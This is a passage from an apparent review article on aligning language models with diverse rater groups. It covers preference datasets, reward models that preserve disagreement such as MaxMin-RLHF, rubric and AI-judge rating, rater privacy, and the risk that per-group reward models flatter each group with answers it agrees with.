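If groups want different things, a developer needs ratings from all of them. PRISM, collected in late 2023, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples representative of the US and UK populations. It recorded their traits and kept each person's ratings separate. Community Alignment is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Such data are expensive. Community Alignment's raters earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Other projects recruit for a particular purpose, such as *CARE* (2025), which had native Chinese, Arabic and Japanese annotators rank answers by how culturally appropriate they were.

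A wider range of raters does not help if all the answers are alike. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that they varied widely in whether they preferred answers reflecting traditional or secular values, and also varied in whether they preferred an emphasis on security or self-expression. But 21 language models, answering the same questions in English, gave mostly secular answers that emphasised self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. When models generated four answers independently, only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, so a rater who wanted such an answer usually could not choose one.

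The remedy was to ask a model to write four answers together that represented diverse values, which raised that share to 60%. The team then fine-tuned models to favour each kind of value. Models tuned on independently generated answers beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, while those tuned on the deliberately varied answers won roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Another language model both chose the preferred answers in training and judged the results, so the experiment shows what models can learn from the data, but not whether users would be happier.

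More data on each person may also bring little benefit. Chen and colleagues cite a follow-up, PRISM-X, which re-recruited 530 of the original participants two years later. Fine-tuning on a person's own preferences was only marginally better than fine-tuning on everyone's.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

The simplest way to preserve disagreement between raters is to train on every rating instead of a single label. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling conflicting toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each method reduced the toxicity of a model's answers.

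| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also merges the raters' views. The advantage over majority voting may therefore come from using more of the information in the ratings, rather than specifically from preserving minority opinions.

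Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, predicts a range of scores for each answer. In the 70/30 example, a wide range for answer 1 would show the developer that it divides people, which a single pooled score would not show. The developer could then favour answers that few raters would strongly dislike. But if the training data contain only anonymous choices, the proof by Saravanan and colleagues implies that a wide range for a given pair need not reflect lasting disagreement.

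MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits separate reward models to clusters of raters. It then trains the language model to

maximise min over g of E[r_g]

where r_g is the score that group g's reward model gives an answer. In other words, it improves results for whichever group the model serves worst. In the 70/30 example, the two groups' reward gaps are 1.39 and −1.39. If each group's scores average zero over the two answers, the solution is to give each answer half the time, ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model.

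That solution would be the same if the smaller group made up only 1% of raters. This protects a minority that wants a gentler tone, but if the minority is wrong about a fact, the model gives the false answer half the time. Developers should therefore remove factual errors before using this method. The method also needs a convention that sets a common zero for all groups' scores. Choices determine only the differences between a group's scores, so "served worst" has no meaning without that common zero. Song and colleagues add that such methods assume different groups ask the same questions.

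Some later methods are designed to separate labeling errors from group differences. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) uses raters' backgrounds to filter out unreliable labels while keeping systematic disagreement. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional ways of combining ratings, and models trained on its output also performed better. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) models several perspectives within each group, so it doesn't treat a group's members as identical.

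Demographic traits limit what any such method can achieve. *DVMap* (2026) trained a model to predict people's values from detailed demographics, using only survey respondents whose values were consistent with those of others with the same traits. The model was 48.6% accurate on new demographic combinations, compared with 45.1% for a strong general-purpose model.

Prompting an existing reward model to represent a particular group takes fewer resources, but it made little difference with any of the three prompts Elle tried: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question answered as a member would. Effect sizes ranged from 0.06 to 0.15. In a separate test, two of five reward models became more likely to reward stereotyped text.

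### Checkable rewards, rubrics and AI raters

For some tasks a program can replace the rater, for instance by comparing an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code. Raters' traits then can't affect the reward directly. However, most conversations can't be checked this way, and raters' preferences from earlier training can still influence the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the last training stage of Tulu 3 used checkable rewards, but the part that estimates future reward started from a reward model trained on preferences. An answer key can also be biased. A medical test whose key used the 2009 kidney equation would reward a model for applying the race multiplier.

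With a rubric, people still make the judgement, but they assess separate criteria. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses a rating form that separates correctness from clarity and length, with checkboxes for problems such as false information. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators saw the correct answer and had to judge correctness first. They could consider fluency, politeness and length only to break ties, and could also declare a tie. These rules directly address the problem of annotators preferring a fluent but wrong answer. As a further proposal, a developer could test whether the rules reduce label bias by comparing group differences under a rubric with those under an ordinary rating form.

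Developers can also write general principles and have a language model judge answers by them, a method called Constitutional AI. A later version drew its principles from public deliberation. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard benchmarks. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale object that these lists of principles are short and usually written without public participation, and that the one public effort they found included only US citizens. A principle such as "be truthful" also doesn't specify which sources to trust.

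AI raters are cheap and available in any number, but they can have offsets of their own. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a judge's tendencies can pass to the new model this way without further human involvement. A judge can have good average accuracy and still have such offsets. The AI judge that Zhang and colleagues used was right in 80–91% of cases, depending on the language and the kind of value, so one overall figure could hide weaker results for some users. Developers should also run the paired dialect tests on AI raters, and can repeat them many times at little cost.

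### Privacy and flattery

Checking ratings by group requires records of raters' traits, and these can identify people even without names. Five age bands, three genders, six racial categories and five levels of education make 450 combinations. With 1,500 raters, each combination would have about three people on average, and many raters would be the only one in theirs. Orlikowski and colleagues found that their model used such unique combinations.

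To protect raters' privacy, developers can record traits in broader categories, store them separately from ratings, and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. But these precautions make it harder to detect problems in small groups. Developers can compare a person's repeated ratings using an anonymous rater number, without recording any traits, although a long series of ratings on politics or health can reveal a lot about that person.

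Serving each group according to its own preferences also risks telling people what they want to hear. Suppose two equally large groups disagree about a fact, and each chooses the answer that agrees with its side 80% of the time. These preferences cancel in the pooled ratings, so if the two answers were equally likely before training, they stay at 50% each. Separate reward models would score the answers 1.39 apart, in opposite directions. With an optimisation strength β of 5, each group would then receive its preferred answer 99.9% of the time. One group would almost always receive a falsehood, though the same result would serve both groups well if the answers differed only in directness.

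One safeguard is to use the same correctness score for everyone and let only matters such as tone and length vary. Users can often state those preferences. Chen and colleagues found that participants who asked for shorter answers in written feedback gave length less weight in their ratings, while those who asked for longer ones gave it more. A setting for length or directness may therefore work better than guessing preferences from someone's age or nationality, and it requires no demographic records.
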